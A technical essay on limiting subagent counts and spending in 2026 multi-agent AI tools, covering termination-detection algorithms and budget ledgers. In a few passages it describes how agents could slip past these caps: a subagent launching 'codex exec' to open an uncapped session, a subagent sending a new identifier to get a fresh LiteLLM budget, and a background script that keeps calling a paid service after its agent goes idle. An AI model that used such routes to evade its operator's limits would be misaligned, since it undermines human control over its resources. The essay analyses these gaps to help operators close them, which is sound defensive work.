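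Codex counts open subagents toward its limit, and a finished subagent may stay open until something closes it. In *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that Codex refused to start more than two subagents. One user blames finished subagents that Codex had not closed and suggests telling it to close them. Another writes that an update seems to have fixed the problem. Similarly, a finished Linux process counts toward the process limit until its parent, or another process acting for it, collects its result.

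Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Subagent Gotchas*, describes a more severe case in which subagents got stuck waiting for instructions. The session's log contained 62 requests to start a subagent but only 15 to close one. Vaughan considers this a strong sign of a leak. That is plausible, but 47 subagents were not necessarily running at once, because some start requests may have failed and some subagents may have ended without a close request. These reports are evidence of wasted capacity rather than overshoot, because the counter blocked subagents that it should have allowed.

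Codex's cap could still miss some agents because it applies to one session. Scripts can run Codex with the command `codex exec`. If the sandbox allows a subagent to run that command and reach OpenAI's servers, the subagent can start a separate session with its own cap. The pids controller would count the new session as a process, but the original Codex session would not count the new session's subagents.

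### Subagents on OpenAI's servers

OpenAI also offers developers a multi-agent feature, now in beta, that runs the whole tree of agents on OpenAI's servers. The model that receives a developer's request can start subagents, which have the same tools and can start subagents of their own. By default, at most three subagents can be active at once across the whole tree. The root agent doesn't count toward this cap, so up to four agents can be active. Developers can raise the cap to any number.

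There is no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents. If three subagents are always active and each takes a minute, a run could start 1,440 in eight hours.

Even a cap on the total number of agents would not limit the amount of work. After a subagent finishes a task, another agent can give it a follow-up task, which starts a new turn. A tree with only three subagents can therefore keep working indefinitely. To limit the work, an operator needs a cap on turns, tool calls or spending.

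Developers can normally cap the number of calls to built-in tools within a response, but OpenAI does not support that setting when the multi-agent feature is on.

OpenAI's servers send every agent a message stating how many agents can be active at once. The message may discourage a model from requesting more, but an instruction alone doesn't enforce the cap. OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether a request beyond the cap fails or waits. If it waits, the deadlock described above could occur, provided that agents still count toward the cap while waiting for their children.

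Developers can try to add their own cap on the total, since OpenAI records each spawn in the response. But OpenAI's servers have already started the subagent by the time the developer's program receives the record. This is equivalent to a post-call check, and the total can exceed the cap by however many subagents start before the program reacts. A program that counts records as they arrive may also miss some, because certain records may appear only in the completed response, according to a comment in OpenAI's sample code.

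If the agents use tools that run on the developer's side, the developer's program has a better place to check. With ordinary web requests, OpenAI's response ends once every active agent has either finished or paused to wait for such a tool. The paused agents can't continue until the program sends the tool results in a new request. Before sending them, the program can count all the spawns so far and stop the run if there are too many. Between pauses, however, the agents can still start any number of subagents.

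### Claude Code and the missing total

Claude Code's scripted workflows cap the total number of agents, according to the third-party summary, while OpenAI's documentation lists no such cap for its products.

| Software | Alive at once | Depth | Ever started |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex, March 2026 defaults | 6 open subagents | 1 | no cap listed |
| Codex, current settings | adjustable, default not stated | no setting listed | no cap listed |
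| OpenAI's multi-agent feature | 3 active subagents | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |
| Claude Code, scripted workflows | 16 | not stated | 1,000 per run |

Unlike the other caps, the cap of 1,000 can be used to calculate the maximum cost of a run. If each agent in a workflow can spend at most $2, the run can cost at most $2,000. This holds only if the count includes every subagent those agents start. An agent that can launch another workflow would get a new allowance of 1,000, so the software would also have to carry the count over from one run to the next.

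## Detecting that a whole tree has stopped

When a tree of agents finishes below its limit, the operator will want to use the remaining money elsewhere. Suppose four agents share an account of $60, and the ledger shows they have spent $22. If the operator gives the other $38 to a new job while one of the four is still working, both may spend it, and the total can exceed the limit by up to $38. The ledger could refuse all further requests from the four agents, but that would interrupt the one still working. To close the account safely without interrupting work, the operator needs termination detection, which means establishing that every agent is idle and that no message that could restart one is still in transit.

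*A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998) lists the rules that these algorithms rely on. An active process may go idle at any time, only an active process may send messages, and an idle process becomes active again only when it receives a message. Under these rules, a tree with no active agents and no messages in transit cannot start again by itself. An agent that is waiting for a model's reply or a timer must count as active, because it can resume work without a message from another agent.

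If one program starts every agent and delivers every message, it only needs to count active agents and undelivered messages. The tree has stopped when the total reaches zero. The program adds one before it delivers a task or starts a subagent, and subtracts one when an agent goes idle or a message arrives at an agent that is already active. Agents that run on several machines and message each other directly have no such count, so they need a distributed method.

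### How a poll goes wrong

Polling the agents one after another can miss one that is still working. As Pai (2018) explains in *Termination Detection*, a process that the poll has not reached yet can wake one that it has already passed. For example, suppose the poll finds agent A idle. Agent B then sends A a task and goes idle. The poll finds B idle too and reports that both have finished, although A is now working.

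Acknowledging each message on arrival doesn't solve this, as the lecture slides *Termination detection* point out. If A acknowledges the task immediately, B is idle and has no unacknowledged messages by the time the poll reaches it, so the poll gives the same wrong result.

The poll could also add up how many messages the agents have sent and received, but two counting errors can cancel out. If a message is still in transit when the poll reaches its recipient, the poll may count it as sent but not as received. If an agent sends a message after the poll has passed it, and the message arrives before the poll reaches the recipient, the poll counts it as received but not as sent. Together, these errors make the totals equal while the first message is still in transit. *Revisiting Credit Distribution Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection* (Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2021) describes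 a remedy called the four-counter algorithm, which polls twice and reports termination only if the sent and received totals from both polls are all equal.

### Acknowledgements that wait for the work to finish

*Termination detection for diffusing computations* (Dijkstra and Scholten, 1979) gives an algorithm for detecting, without polling, that a computation has finished. The computation starts at one machine and spreads as machines delegate subtasks to others, as a tree of agents does. In the algorithm, an acknowledgement can mean that the work resulting from a message has finished, not just that the message has arrived.

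Each agent counts the messages it has sent that are still unacknowledged. When a message brings an agent into the computation, the sender becomes that agent's parent. The agent may acknowledge messages from other agents at any time, but it can acknowledge its parent's message only when it is idle, has acknowledged everything else and is not waiting for any acknowledgements. Once it does, it leaves the computation, although a later message can bring it back with a different parent.

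The table follows a root and three other agents. Each number shows how many acknowledgements an agent is still waiting for after the event.

| Event | Root | A | B | C |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1. Root starts A and B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. A starts C, then goes idle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. B asks C a question, and C acknowledges it at once | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. B finishes and acknowledges Root's message | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
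| 5. C sends B new work, then goes idle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. B finishes and acknowledges C's message | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. C acknowledges A's message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. A acknowledges Root's message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the third event, C can acknowledge B's question immediately because C already has a parent, A. At the fifth, B rejoins the computation with C as its parent. A poll that found A and B idle after the fourth event and C idle after the fifth would report that everyone had finished, even though B was working. In Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm, Root is still waiting for A, which is waiting for C, which is waiting for B.

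Dijkstra and Scholten prove that Root never reports termination too early by showing that parent links always connect every agent in the computation to Root. They call these links the engagement tree. An agent joins the tree when it receives a message from an agent already in it, so the new agent is connected to Root too. An agent leaves only when it is waiting for no acknowledgements, which means it has no children to cut off. The sender of a message in transit also stays in the tree, because it is still waiting for that message's acknowledgement. When Root is idle and waiting for no acknowledgements, it has no children, so no agent is working and no task is under way.

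Root also eventually finds out that the work has ended. Once agents stop sending new messages, each acknowledgement reduces the number outstanding, and some agent at the end of a chain can always leave, so the last acknowledgement reaches Root after a finite number of steps.

If agents communicate only with their parents, the algorithm amounts to the familiar rule that an agent reports completion only after all its subagents have. If the platform also caps the number of active agents, waiting parents could take up places that their subagents need to run. The platform can free those places by unloading the waiting parents' conversations, while a small program keeps each agent's counter and the link to its parent.

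### Credit that returns to the root

Mattern and Huang independently published another solution in 1989. The root starts with a credit of 1. Whenever an agent sends a message, it attaches part of its credit, and the recipient adds it to its own. An agent that goes idle returns all its credit to the root. The root reports termination when it is idle and its credit is 1 again.

The table shows the same events, with each agent attaching half its credit to every message. Root sends A one half, then sends B half of what remains.

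| Event | Root | A | B | C |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1. Root starts A and B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2. A starts C, goes idle and returns its credit | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3. B asks C a question | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 4. B finishes and returns its credit | 5/8 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 5. C sends B new work, goes idle and returns its credit | 13/16 | 0 | 3/16 | 0 |
| 6. B finishes and returns its credit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

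The credits always add up to 1, including those in transit. Every active agent and every message carries some credit, so the root cannot hold all of it until everything has stopped. After the fifth event, the root is still missing 3/16, so something is still active. Unlike in Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm, A can leave as soon as it finishes its own work, even though C is still working.

The fractions become a problem in long computations. An agent that starts with a credit of 1 and halves it with each message has 2⁻⁵⁴ left after 54 messages. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴ rounds to 1. If the root adds up credits in this format and only that last piece is missing, it can report that the tree has stopped while an agent is still working.

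Mattern suggested using only credits of the form 2⁻ʸ and storing each one as the whole number y. Halving a credit then adds one to y. But an agent can't always merge two such credits into one of the same form, so an active agent sends any credit it receives straight back to the root, which requires extra messages.

Bosilca and colleagues use whole numbers instead. An agent that is running out of credit borrows more from a controlling process, which adds the loan to the total it expects back. If the agent has no credit, it has to hold its messages until the loan arrives. An agent that sends several messages at once divides its credit equally among them and itself. An agent that starts five subagents this way keeps a sixth of its credit, whereas repeated halving would leave it with 1/32. In simulations with up to 202,007 tasks and an initial credit of 2³² per process, processes almost never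 had to borrow.

For most agent trees, exact fractions would be simpler. A credit that has been halved 1,000 times needs about 1,000 binary digits, or 125 bytes, which is much smaller than a typical prompt.

### The cost of detection

Chandy and Misra proved in *How Processes Learn* (1985) that, in the worst case, any algorithm for detecting termination needs at least as many control messages, sent only for that purpose, as the computation itself sends. An agent that goes idle cannot tell from its own records whether others are still working. If it is the last one and sends nothing, nobody will find out that the tree has stopped. It therefore sometimes has to send a report while others are still working, and it may have to send another after its next task.

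Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm sends exactly one acknowledgement per message, so it meets this bound. In the example, it sent five acknowledgements for five messages. The credit scheme needed only four returns because C combined the credit from A and B, then passed on or returned all of it at once.

The bound applies to the worst case, and some computations need far fewer control messages. Bosilca and colleagues analysed a single task that moves at random among many processes. In their scheme, a process that hands over its last task sends all its credit with it, so it has none to return. For 100 processes and an average of 1,000 moves, their formulas give at most 200 control messages, compared with about 100,000 for the four-counter algorithm. But in their simulations of growing task trees, the four-counter algorithm sometimes needed fewer messages when the software assigned tasks at random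 to more than 100 processes.

Polling can require many more control messages. According to Matocha and Camp, many algorithms that repeatedly poll every process may need one full round for each message in the computation. For a tree of 781 agents that exchange 5,000 messages, that comes to about 3.9 million control messages. Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm needs 5,000 short acknowledgements for the same tree, a negligible overhead compared with the model calls.

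A consistent snapshot, as described by Chandy and Lamport, can also detect termination. Agents don't have to track acknowledgements or credit beforehand, so an operator can start a snapshot at any time. If it shows no active agents and no messages in transit, the tree has stopped. If it shows activity, the operator can conclude only that the tree had not stopped when the snapshot began. The tree may have stopped since, so the operator has to take another snapshot.

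Each snapshot requires a marker on every channel in each direction. For 781 agents, that means 1,560 markers if agents communicate only with their parents and children, or 609,180 if any agent can message any other. The channels must also deliver messages without errors and in the order sent, whereas Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm works even if messages arrive out of order. Chandy and Lamport also assume a fixed set of processes, so the software would have to treat each future subagent as a process that stays dormant until its first message.

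### Money and credit in one ledger

When an agent splits money or credit, the parts add up to the original amount. Agents return all their credit when they stop, but they spend some of their money. If a root hands out $45 and gets $22 back, the missing $23 may be spent, or an agent may still be holding some of it. A ledger can track both money and credit to settle this, because once all the credit has come back, no agent is still running and holding money.

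Suppose the root in the example has $60. It gives A $30 and B $15, and A passes $15 to C. C later sends B new work along with $5. The table shows the totals after each event that changes them.

| Event | Root's money | Other agents' money | Spent | Root's credit |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1. Root starts A and B | $15 | $45 | $0 | 1/4 |
| 2. A starts C, spends $9 and returns $6 | $21 | $30 | $9 | 1/2 |
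| 4. B spends $5 and returns $10 | $31 | $15 | $14 | 5/8 |
| 5. C spends $8, gives B $5 and returns $2 | $33 | $5 | $22 | 13/16 |
| 6. B spends $1 and returns $4 | $37 | $0 | $23 | 1 |

After the fifth event, the root can safely reuse the $33 it holds, because the other agents have given that money up. It cannot yet reuse all $38 of the unspent budget, because B still holds $5 of it. Once the credit is back to 1, no other agent is active, so the root can be sure that the missing $23 is spent. If the agents drew on one shared account instead of holding separate allowances, the whole $38 would have to stay in that account until B finished.

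This works only if an agent settles all its calls before it goes idle and returns its remaining money and all its credit in a single message. If the agent sent the credit separately, it could arrive first, and the root would report termination while some of the money was still in transit. An agent that has run out of money must still be able to send and return credit, since it may have local work to finish.

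A system can track credit separately for a subtree within a larger tree. Bosilca and colleagues describe a variant in which a process that has run out of credit issues its own, and returns what it owes to the original root only after its own credit has come back. An operator could likewise give each subtree its own unit of credit. The software would have to keep the credits separate and attach the subtree's credit to any message that leaves it. If an agent in one subtree gave work to an agent in another, the first subtree would not count as finished until that work was done.

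Before releasing the balance, the operator also has to prevent outsiders from restarting the subtree on its old account. In Dijkstra and Scholten's model, the outside world starts the computation only once, but a subagent may receive a message from another branch, a user or a scheduled job at any time. Chandy and Lamport suggest numbering the phases of a computation, so that "phase 1 has terminated" remains true even if phase 2 begins. Similarly, any message that arrives after the first account closes would need a second account with new money.

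A subtree's remaining balance is therefore safe to release when all of its credit has been returned, every call has a final cost, and the ledger no longer accepts charges to the subtree's account. If a call's cost is still unknown, the operator can keep that call's full reservation charged and release the rest.

### Crashes, duplicates and detached processes

An agent that crashes never returns its credit. If B crashes after the fifth event, the root stays at 13/16 and never reports termination. The $5 that B held stays stranded, but no agent spends it twice. With Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm, C would likewise wait forever for B's acknowledgement.

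A duplicate message is more dangerous. C returned 3/16 at the fifth event, the same amount B still held. If the network delivered that return twice, the root would hold 13/16 + 3/16 = 1 and report termination while B was still working. Credit transfers therefore need unique numbers, just as money transfers do.

Credit-based detection can miss a process that holds no credit. Suppose an agent runs a shell command that leaves a script running in the background, and the script continues to call a paid service. The agent goes idle and returns its credit, so the root reports that everything has stopped. Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm would also miss the script, because the agent never sent it a message that needed an acknowledgement. The software must either give every background process its own credit or make the agent keep its credit until the process exits.

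The software that runs the agent should also decide when the agent is idle, instead of relying on the model's statement that it has finished. As of 1998, Matocha and Camp had found no termination detection algorithm that could cope with processes that send false information.

Recovering from an agent's crash requires first establishing that it has crashed. Chandy and Misra proved that other processes cannot detect a failure without a timeout, since a failed process sends nothing and a slow one may also send nothing for a while. A timeout is reliable only if there is a known limit on how slow a working process can be. Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman explain in *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (2026) that detecting termination despite crashes requires a perfect failure detector, which eventually detects every crash and never reports a working process as crashed.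 Building one requires known limits on network delays, execution times and clock drift.

If those limits exist, the program running the agent on each machine can send a regular signal called a heartbeat. Suppose it sends one every second and no heartbeat can arrive more than ten seconds late. More than 11 seconds of silence then proves that the program has crashed. The program can keep sending heartbeats while it waits for a long model call. But a laptop that sleeps for an hour and then resumes would violate the limits.

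Even with a perfect failure detector, the crashed agent's children remain a problem. Matocha and Camp describe a version of Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm by Lai and Wu in which these children adopt the coordinator as their new parent. Suppose A crashes after the fourth event in the example, while C is working. Root stops waiting for A and has no other acknowledgements outstanding. C's request for adoption might still be in transit, so Root could wrongly report termination while C is still working. Lai and Wu's algorithm needs additional steps to prevent this.

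Fokkink and colleagues use a different method, based on an algorithm by Safra. The processes pass a token around a ring, and each holds it until idle. The token adds up the number of messages each process has sent minus the number it has received. If the total is zero, and no message has crossed the token's path in a way that could distort the count, the computation has terminated. Each process keeps a separate count for every other process, so it can discard its count for any that crash. If a crash may have destroyed the token, the process before the crashed one in the ring sends a backup, and sequence numbers prevent the others from accepting both.

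This version tolerates any number of crashes. Each crash adds one token message and perhaps another trip around the ring. The token carries one number per process, or about 6 kilobytes for 781 agents at 8 bytes each. Since the algorithm assumes a fixed set of processes, an operator could form the ring from machines instead of agents and have each machine count its own active agents.

Fokkink and colleagues also checked the algorithm by computer and found a subtle bug in an earlier version they had published. In the corrected version, a sole surviving process updates its list of crashed processes before it announces termination, so a late message from one of them cannot wake it. Operators should therefore use a proven algorithm instead of inventing one.

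Restarting crashed agents makes detection harder still, because an agent that looks finished may resume from a saved session. *Termination Detection in an Asynchronous Distributed System with Crash-Recovery Failures* (Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal, 2006) shows that if processes may recover after a crash, detecting termination would require a failure detector that can predict the future. *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model*, by the same researchers, identifies conditions under which an algorithm can work if it is allowed a finite number of mistakes. With a budget, a single mistake could release money that an agent is about to spend. It is safer to treat every crash as permanent, block the old agent's messages and charges, and give any replacement a new identity and a new allowance.

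A crashed agent's requests can still incur charges after the surviving agents have terminated. Under Fokkink and colleagues' definition, a computation can count as terminated while a crashed process's messages are still in transit, provided that their recipients have also crashed or will ignore them. A payment provider will not ignore a request just because the agent that sent it has crashed, so the ledger has to keep that agent's open reservations charged, as it does after a lease expires.

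### Detecting termination does not cause it

Dijkstra and Scholten considered only computations in which every process sends a finite number of messages, and their algorithm does not make a computation finite. In an endless chain of handovers like the one *LCM* describes, the root will never report termination, so an observer watching only the root can't tell the chain from a long but useful job.

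A spending limit can help a tree stop. If every model call costs at least one cent, a $60 budget allows at most 6,000 calls. After that, agents can only finish work that costs nothing, and that work needs its own limit on time or number of actions. Once the last agent goes idle, the detector can report that the tree has stopped. If the operator orders the tree to halt earlier, a detector can confirm that the order has reached every agent it covers, but it cannot make any of them stop.

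## Budget enforcement in agent software of 2026

If an agent crashes during a call, the ledger has to keep the call's reservation, and the system has to determine the charge later. *Agent libOS*, which runs AI agents much as an operating system runs programs, sets out detailed rules for this. It gives each agent a parent, a status and a budget. When an agent uses a resource, the runtime charges that agent and every agent above it. An agent's budget therefore limits its whole subtree, as in the payment protocol *AESP*.

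The runtime counts model calls, tool calls, tokens, bytes read and written, processor time and several other resources, but not money. To enforce a dollar limit, an operator would have to convert it into a token limit using the highest price per token that any agent in the tree might pay.

### From reservation to settlement

When an agent calls a model, the runtime takes four steps:

1. It reserves one model call and the maximum number of tokens the call may use, at the agent and at every ancestor. In the same database transaction, it saves a record of the call it is about to make. If any ancestor has too little left, the transaction fails and changes nothing.
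2. Just before sending the call, it checks again that the agent still has permission and that the destination has not changed.
3. It sends the call and records what happened.
4. It settles the reservation at every level. If this step fails, the call has already taken place, so the reservation stays open until the runtime can recover.

The charge depends on what the runtime can establish about the call:

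| Outcome | Example | Charge |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The call certainly never started | The agent lost its permission just before sending | Nothing |
| The call ran and its usage is known | The provider's reply lists the tokens | Measured usage |
| The call may have run, but its usage is unknown | The connection failed after sending | The full reservation |

As in Zhu and Wang's protocol, the runtime does not treat a lost reply or a timeout as proof that a call never ran. If the replies to 40 calls were lost and the runtime returned the 20,000 tokens reserved for each, the tree could exceed its limit by up to 800,000 tokens. Counting the full reservations as used avoids this, though it may waste just as many tokens. The runtime also never retries an ambiguous call automatically, because the provider might run it twice and charge for both.

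### After a crash

If the runtime crashes before it completes the transaction in step 1, the database has no record of the call and the provider has not received it. If it crashes later, the reservation and the record of the planned call survive. On restart, the runtime releases the reservation only if it can confirm that it never sent the call. If it can't confirm this and the provider can't supply a receipt, it counts the maximum against the budget and marks the outcome as unknown.

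The runtime checks for such receipts before it settles old reservations, and no agent can run until recovery is complete. Only one instance of the runtime can use the database at a time, so two instances cannot spend from the same budget. Users can also save an agent and start a copy of it later. The copy must reserve its saved budget from its current parent, so it cannot bring back money the tree has already spent.

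*Agent libOS* reports a test in which processes crashed at six points in this procedure while a separate log tracked what the provider received. In all six cases, the provider received the call at most once, and the runtime flagged uncertain calls for a person to examine. In another test, the runtime handled all 1,000 unfinished operations among 100,000 records of past operations.

In 12 runs with a real language model, the agents completed their tasks and stayed within their permissions. They made 189 model calls, which took 195 requests to the provider. The runtime counts a call and its retries as one call, so if a provider charges for failed attempts, the bill can exceed the amount recorded against the budget.

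None of the published experiments had several agents compete for the last of a shared budget, so there is stronger evidence that recovery works than that the limit holds when many agents spend at once.

### Two grandchildren and the last dollar

In this example, each agent's spending is also charged to all its ancestors. A root has a limit of $100, and its children A and B have limits of $60 each. The children's limits can add up to more than $100 because the root's limit still caps their combined spending. A's subtree has spent $48 and B's has spent $51, which leaves $1 at the root. A's child A1 and B's child B1 each request a call that could cost $0.80, and both have enough in their own budgets.

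| Event | Left at A | Left at B | Left at the root |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Start | $12.00 | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| A1 reserves $0.80 | $11.20 | $9.00 | $0.20 |
| B1 requests $0.80 and is refused | $11.20 | $9.00 | $0.20 |
| A1's call costs $0.10 | $11.90 | $9.00 | $0.90 |
| B1 tries again and reserves $0.80 | $11.90 | $8.20 | $0.10 |

If A1's reply had got lost, the full $0.80 would have stayed charged, and the root would not have had enough for B1's call.

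The limit can fail if the software checks each level separately and deducts the money afterwards. A1 and B1 would both find $1 at the root and go ahead, and the tree could overshoot by $0.60. Locking the records of A and B would not prevent this, because A1 and B1 share only the root's record.

The software could instead deduct at each level in turn and undo the deductions if a higher level refuses, as the Linux kernel does when it counts processes. This keeps the total within the limit but sometimes causes an unnecessary refusal. If the program crashes before it undoes the deduction, B permanently loses the $0.80. A single transaction across all levels avoids both problems.

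The disadvantage is that every call in the tree has to update the root's record twice, once to reserve and once to settle. If each update takes 5 milliseconds and updates run one at a time, the root can handle 100 calls a second. The earlier tree of 781 agents, with one call per agent every ten seconds, would use 78% of that capacity. If the calls came at random times, each update would wait about 9 milliseconds on average. If all 781 agents called at the same moment, the last would wait about four seconds to reserve, which is tolerable for a model call.

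Small operations are more of a problem. If each of the 781 agents also read one file a second, charging every read to the root would require almost four times the root's capacity. An operator could solve this by giving each subtree part of the allowance in advance, but some of it might then go unused in subtrees that don't need it.

*budget_context*, a Rust library, also charges every ancestor, but it works only within one running program and limits only code that consults it. It automatically releases a task's reservation when the task ends, which is convenient if the task never made its call. But if someone cancels the task after it sends the call and before the program records the cost, the reserved money returns to the budget even though the provider may still charge for the call.

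### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) divides the budget among subagents before they start work. A contract has seven parts: the input an agent accepts, the output it must deliver, the tools it may use, its resource limits, its time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the contract. The resource limits can cover tokens, calls, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and dollars, and reaching any of them ends the contract. A parent can issue contracts to subagents as long as their budgets total no more than its own.

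Ye and Tan recommend keeping 10 to 15% of the token budget in reserve and dividing the rest in one of three ways: equally, in proportion to each task's expected difficulty, or by negotiation. With 100,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, three subagents would get 30,000 each in an equal split. If the parent expected their tasks to need effort in the ratio 3:2:1, the subagents would get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. In a negotiation, each agent requests an amount and a coordinator decides how much to grant, up to a cap per agent. When a subagent finishes, its unused tokens go into a pool for the others.

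In Ye and Tan's main test of this method, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) worked one after another on 50 topics, with 100,000 tokens for each topic. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule that the parts must not exceed the whole, but they checked this for the budgets the parent handed out, not for what the agents used. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. A reserve of 10 to 15% would not have covered the extra 16,000 if the other two agents had used their full shares. Because the agents took turns, the test also could not reveal a race condition between them.

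Ye and Tan acknowledge that their software measures a call's usage only after the call, so a single call can exceed the budget. They suggest capping output to limit each call's usage, but their check does not reserve the capped amount beforehand.

A second experiment compared limited and unlimited agents on 70 programming problems. The limited agents used 90% fewer tokens, averaging 3,461 instead of 34,606. They solved 37 problems instead of 42, a difference that could be due to chance. The token limit was 50,000, so it probably had little to do with the saving. More likely causes are that the limited agents could make only three attempts instead of six and that their prompts included the remaining budget. A few very long runs also raised the unlimited agents' average. The experiment is better evidence for limiting the number of attempts than for dividing a token budget.

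### Tools that check between calls

Ye and Tan also surveyed eight agent frameworks. All eight could limit rounds and running time, but none had built-in dollar budgets that a parent agent could divide among its subagents. Several newer tools let a whole tree of agents share one budget.

Docker's agent software can limit dollars, tokens and working time. According to Docker's *Budget*, all subagents in a run share one budget, because with separate budgets a run could multiply its limit by starting more subagents. The software checks the budget between turns, so a turn in progress can exceed the limit. In Docker's example, a run with a $0.03 limit stops at $0.0312. If several subagents are working at once, each can have a turn in progress when the limit is reached.

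If Docker's software has no price for a model, using that model adds nothing to the dollar total. The software shows a warning but lets the run continue. The dollar limit has no effect on that model until the user enters a price, though a token limit still works.

Claude Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's servers, avoid this problem by not starting a session with a dollar budget if any of its models has no list price. Anthropic's *Session budgets* explains that all agents in a session share one budget, which also covers web searches and running time. The server checks the total before each model request. Anthropic says a session can exceed its budget by at most one request per agent, and gives the example of a session with a 50-cent limit that ends at 53 cents. A session that reaches its limit pauses, and continues if the user raises the limit.

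Anthropic's Agent SDK has a similar setting for agents that run on a developer's own computer. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* warns that the SDK's dollar figures are estimates from a price table in the software and can differ from the bill. The total includes spending by subagents. A run can exceed a small limit by a large proportion. In a test described in LinuxJedi's *When the Docs Fall Short*, the user set Claude Code's dollar limit to $0.01 and asked for a 2,000-word essay. The run ended after one turn and about $0.08.

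LiteLLM, a proxy that forwards calls to many model providers, groups calls into sessions by an identifier that the caller sends. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a check before each call that counts only the costs of earlier successful calls. Khan's tests showed that this kind of check lets an agent overspend. LiteLLM can also limit the number of calls. If each call costs at most $1, a limit of 25 calls keeps a session with a $5 budget from spending more than $25, even if all 25 run at once.

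LiteLLM can require an identifier, but its documentation does not describe any check that a subagent uses its parent's identifier. A subagent that sends a new identifier would get a new budget.

Everruns, a platform for running agents, charges each call and checks the balance afterwards. Everruns' *Budgets* describes a slight overshoot as expected. Users can create budgets for a person or an organisation, but Everruns does not yet enforce them when it checks a session.

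### Codex and its shared token budget

Codex gained a token budget for a whole tree of agents in June 2026, through three code changes by rka-oai. rka-oai's *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)* (2026) lets users give input and output tokens different weights, which both default to 1. Its example counts each output token as 1 and each input token as 0.1, so a call with 50,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens counts as 6,000. With these weights, a limit of 100,000 would let a tree read a million new input tokens.

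According to rka-oai's *[codex] rollout budget implementation (2/N)* (2026), the main agent and its subagents share one token budget, and Codex deducts each response's tokens when the response is complete. Codex also tells the agents how much is left, by default each time they have together used another 10% of the budget. If a user undoes a turn, Codex does not refund the turn's tokens, because the agents have already done the work.

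When the budget runs out, each of the other agents keeps running until Codex next deducts tokens for one of that agent's responses. rka-oai's *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)* (2026) calls this "intentionally a soft boundary". An agent that is running a tool when the budget runs out can therefore make another model request before it stops. A turn that starts after the budget runs out can also get one response, so a script that keeps starting new turns keeps increasing the overshoot.

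### A check before each new agent

The Rust library car-multi checks its budget only when a program starts another agent. According to Common Agent Runtime's *car-multi 0.25.0*, the library can exactly enforce a limit on the number of agents. In one of its tests, the limit was set to 50 and 16 threads each tried 100 times to start an agent. Exactly 50 attempts succeeded.

The library's spending limit is much looser. The library adds up the costs that agents report when they finish, so an agent can make any number of calls between checks. When a program starts a batch of agents at once, they all pass the check before any has reported a cost. According to the documentation, spending can exceed the limit by at most the cost of one agent or one parallel batch.

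The overshoot can be larger than that because the library does not record the costs of agents that fail. If each attempt costs $2 and fails, a program can keep retrying without reaching its dollar limit. A limit on the number of agents would stop the retries. The budget also doesn't prevent the first agent from starting, even when it is set to zero.

### Reservation in released software

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (August 2026) contains Python code that developers can add to their own programs. The code gets an input token count from OpenAI, reserves the maximum cost of the call, and settles the reservation when the response arrives. It prices all input at the highest input rate and turns off automatic retries.

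In OpenAI's example, which uses invented prices, an agent has $0.02 to answer a support ticket. Each call has 1,200 input tokens at up to $8 per million and at most 250 output tokens at $20 per million, so the code reserves $0.0146 before each call. The first call costs $0.01. The code refuses a second because the remaining $0.01 is less than the amount it must reserve, even though another call with the same usage would have cost exactly $0.01.

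If the code cannot confirm what a call cost, it keeps the reservation and permanently blocks the run. This is simple and safe for a support ticket, but it makes large trees fragile. If one reply in 10,000 gets lost, a tree that makes 5,000 calls has a 39% chance of losing at least one reply and stopping. *Agent libOS* charges the maximum for the lost call instead, although its mode for long tasks also waits for a person before continuing.

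As with Khan's library, subagents can share this budget only if they run in the same process. The code doesn't cover agents that run on OpenAI's servers, so it can't limit the hosted multi-agent feature. It also doesn't count charges for hosted tools such as web search.

*budget* (2026), a Go library, by default checks whether any money is left before each action and charges for the action afterwards. Developers can also have it reserve each action's estimated cost in advance, to stop parallel subagents from all passing the same check. According to the documentation, the total then stays within the limit if the estimates are high enough, but the rule it describes is slightly too permissive. The rule allows an action whenever existing charges and reservations are below the limit, without checking that the new reservation also fits. With a $10 limit and $9.90 already charged or reserved, it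 would allow an action that could cost $0.50, and the total could reach $10.40.

### Comparing the designs

In the table, "derived" marks entries that follow from a design but do not appear in its documentation.

| Software | What it counts | When it checks | Shared with subagents? | Worst overshoot |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| *Agent libOS* | Calls, tokens and other resources, not money | Before each call, with a reservation | Yes | Zero if no call exceeds its maximum (derived) |
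| Agent Contracts | Tokens, calls, time, dollars | After each action | No, each gets a share | One call per running agent (derived) |
| Docker's agent | Dollars, tokens, working time | Between turns | Yes | One turn per running agent (derived) |
| Claude Managed Agents | Dollars at list prices | Before each request | Yes | One request per agent |
| Claude Agent SDK | Estimated dollars | After each response (derived) | Yes (derived) | One response per running agent (derived) |
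| LiteLLM | Dollars, calls | Before each call | If they send the same identifier (derived) | All calls in flight (derived) |
| Everruns | Dollars, tokens, credits | After each call | Not stated | All calls in flight (derived) |
| Codex | Weighted tokens | After each response | Yes | One response per agent, plus one per later turn (derived) |
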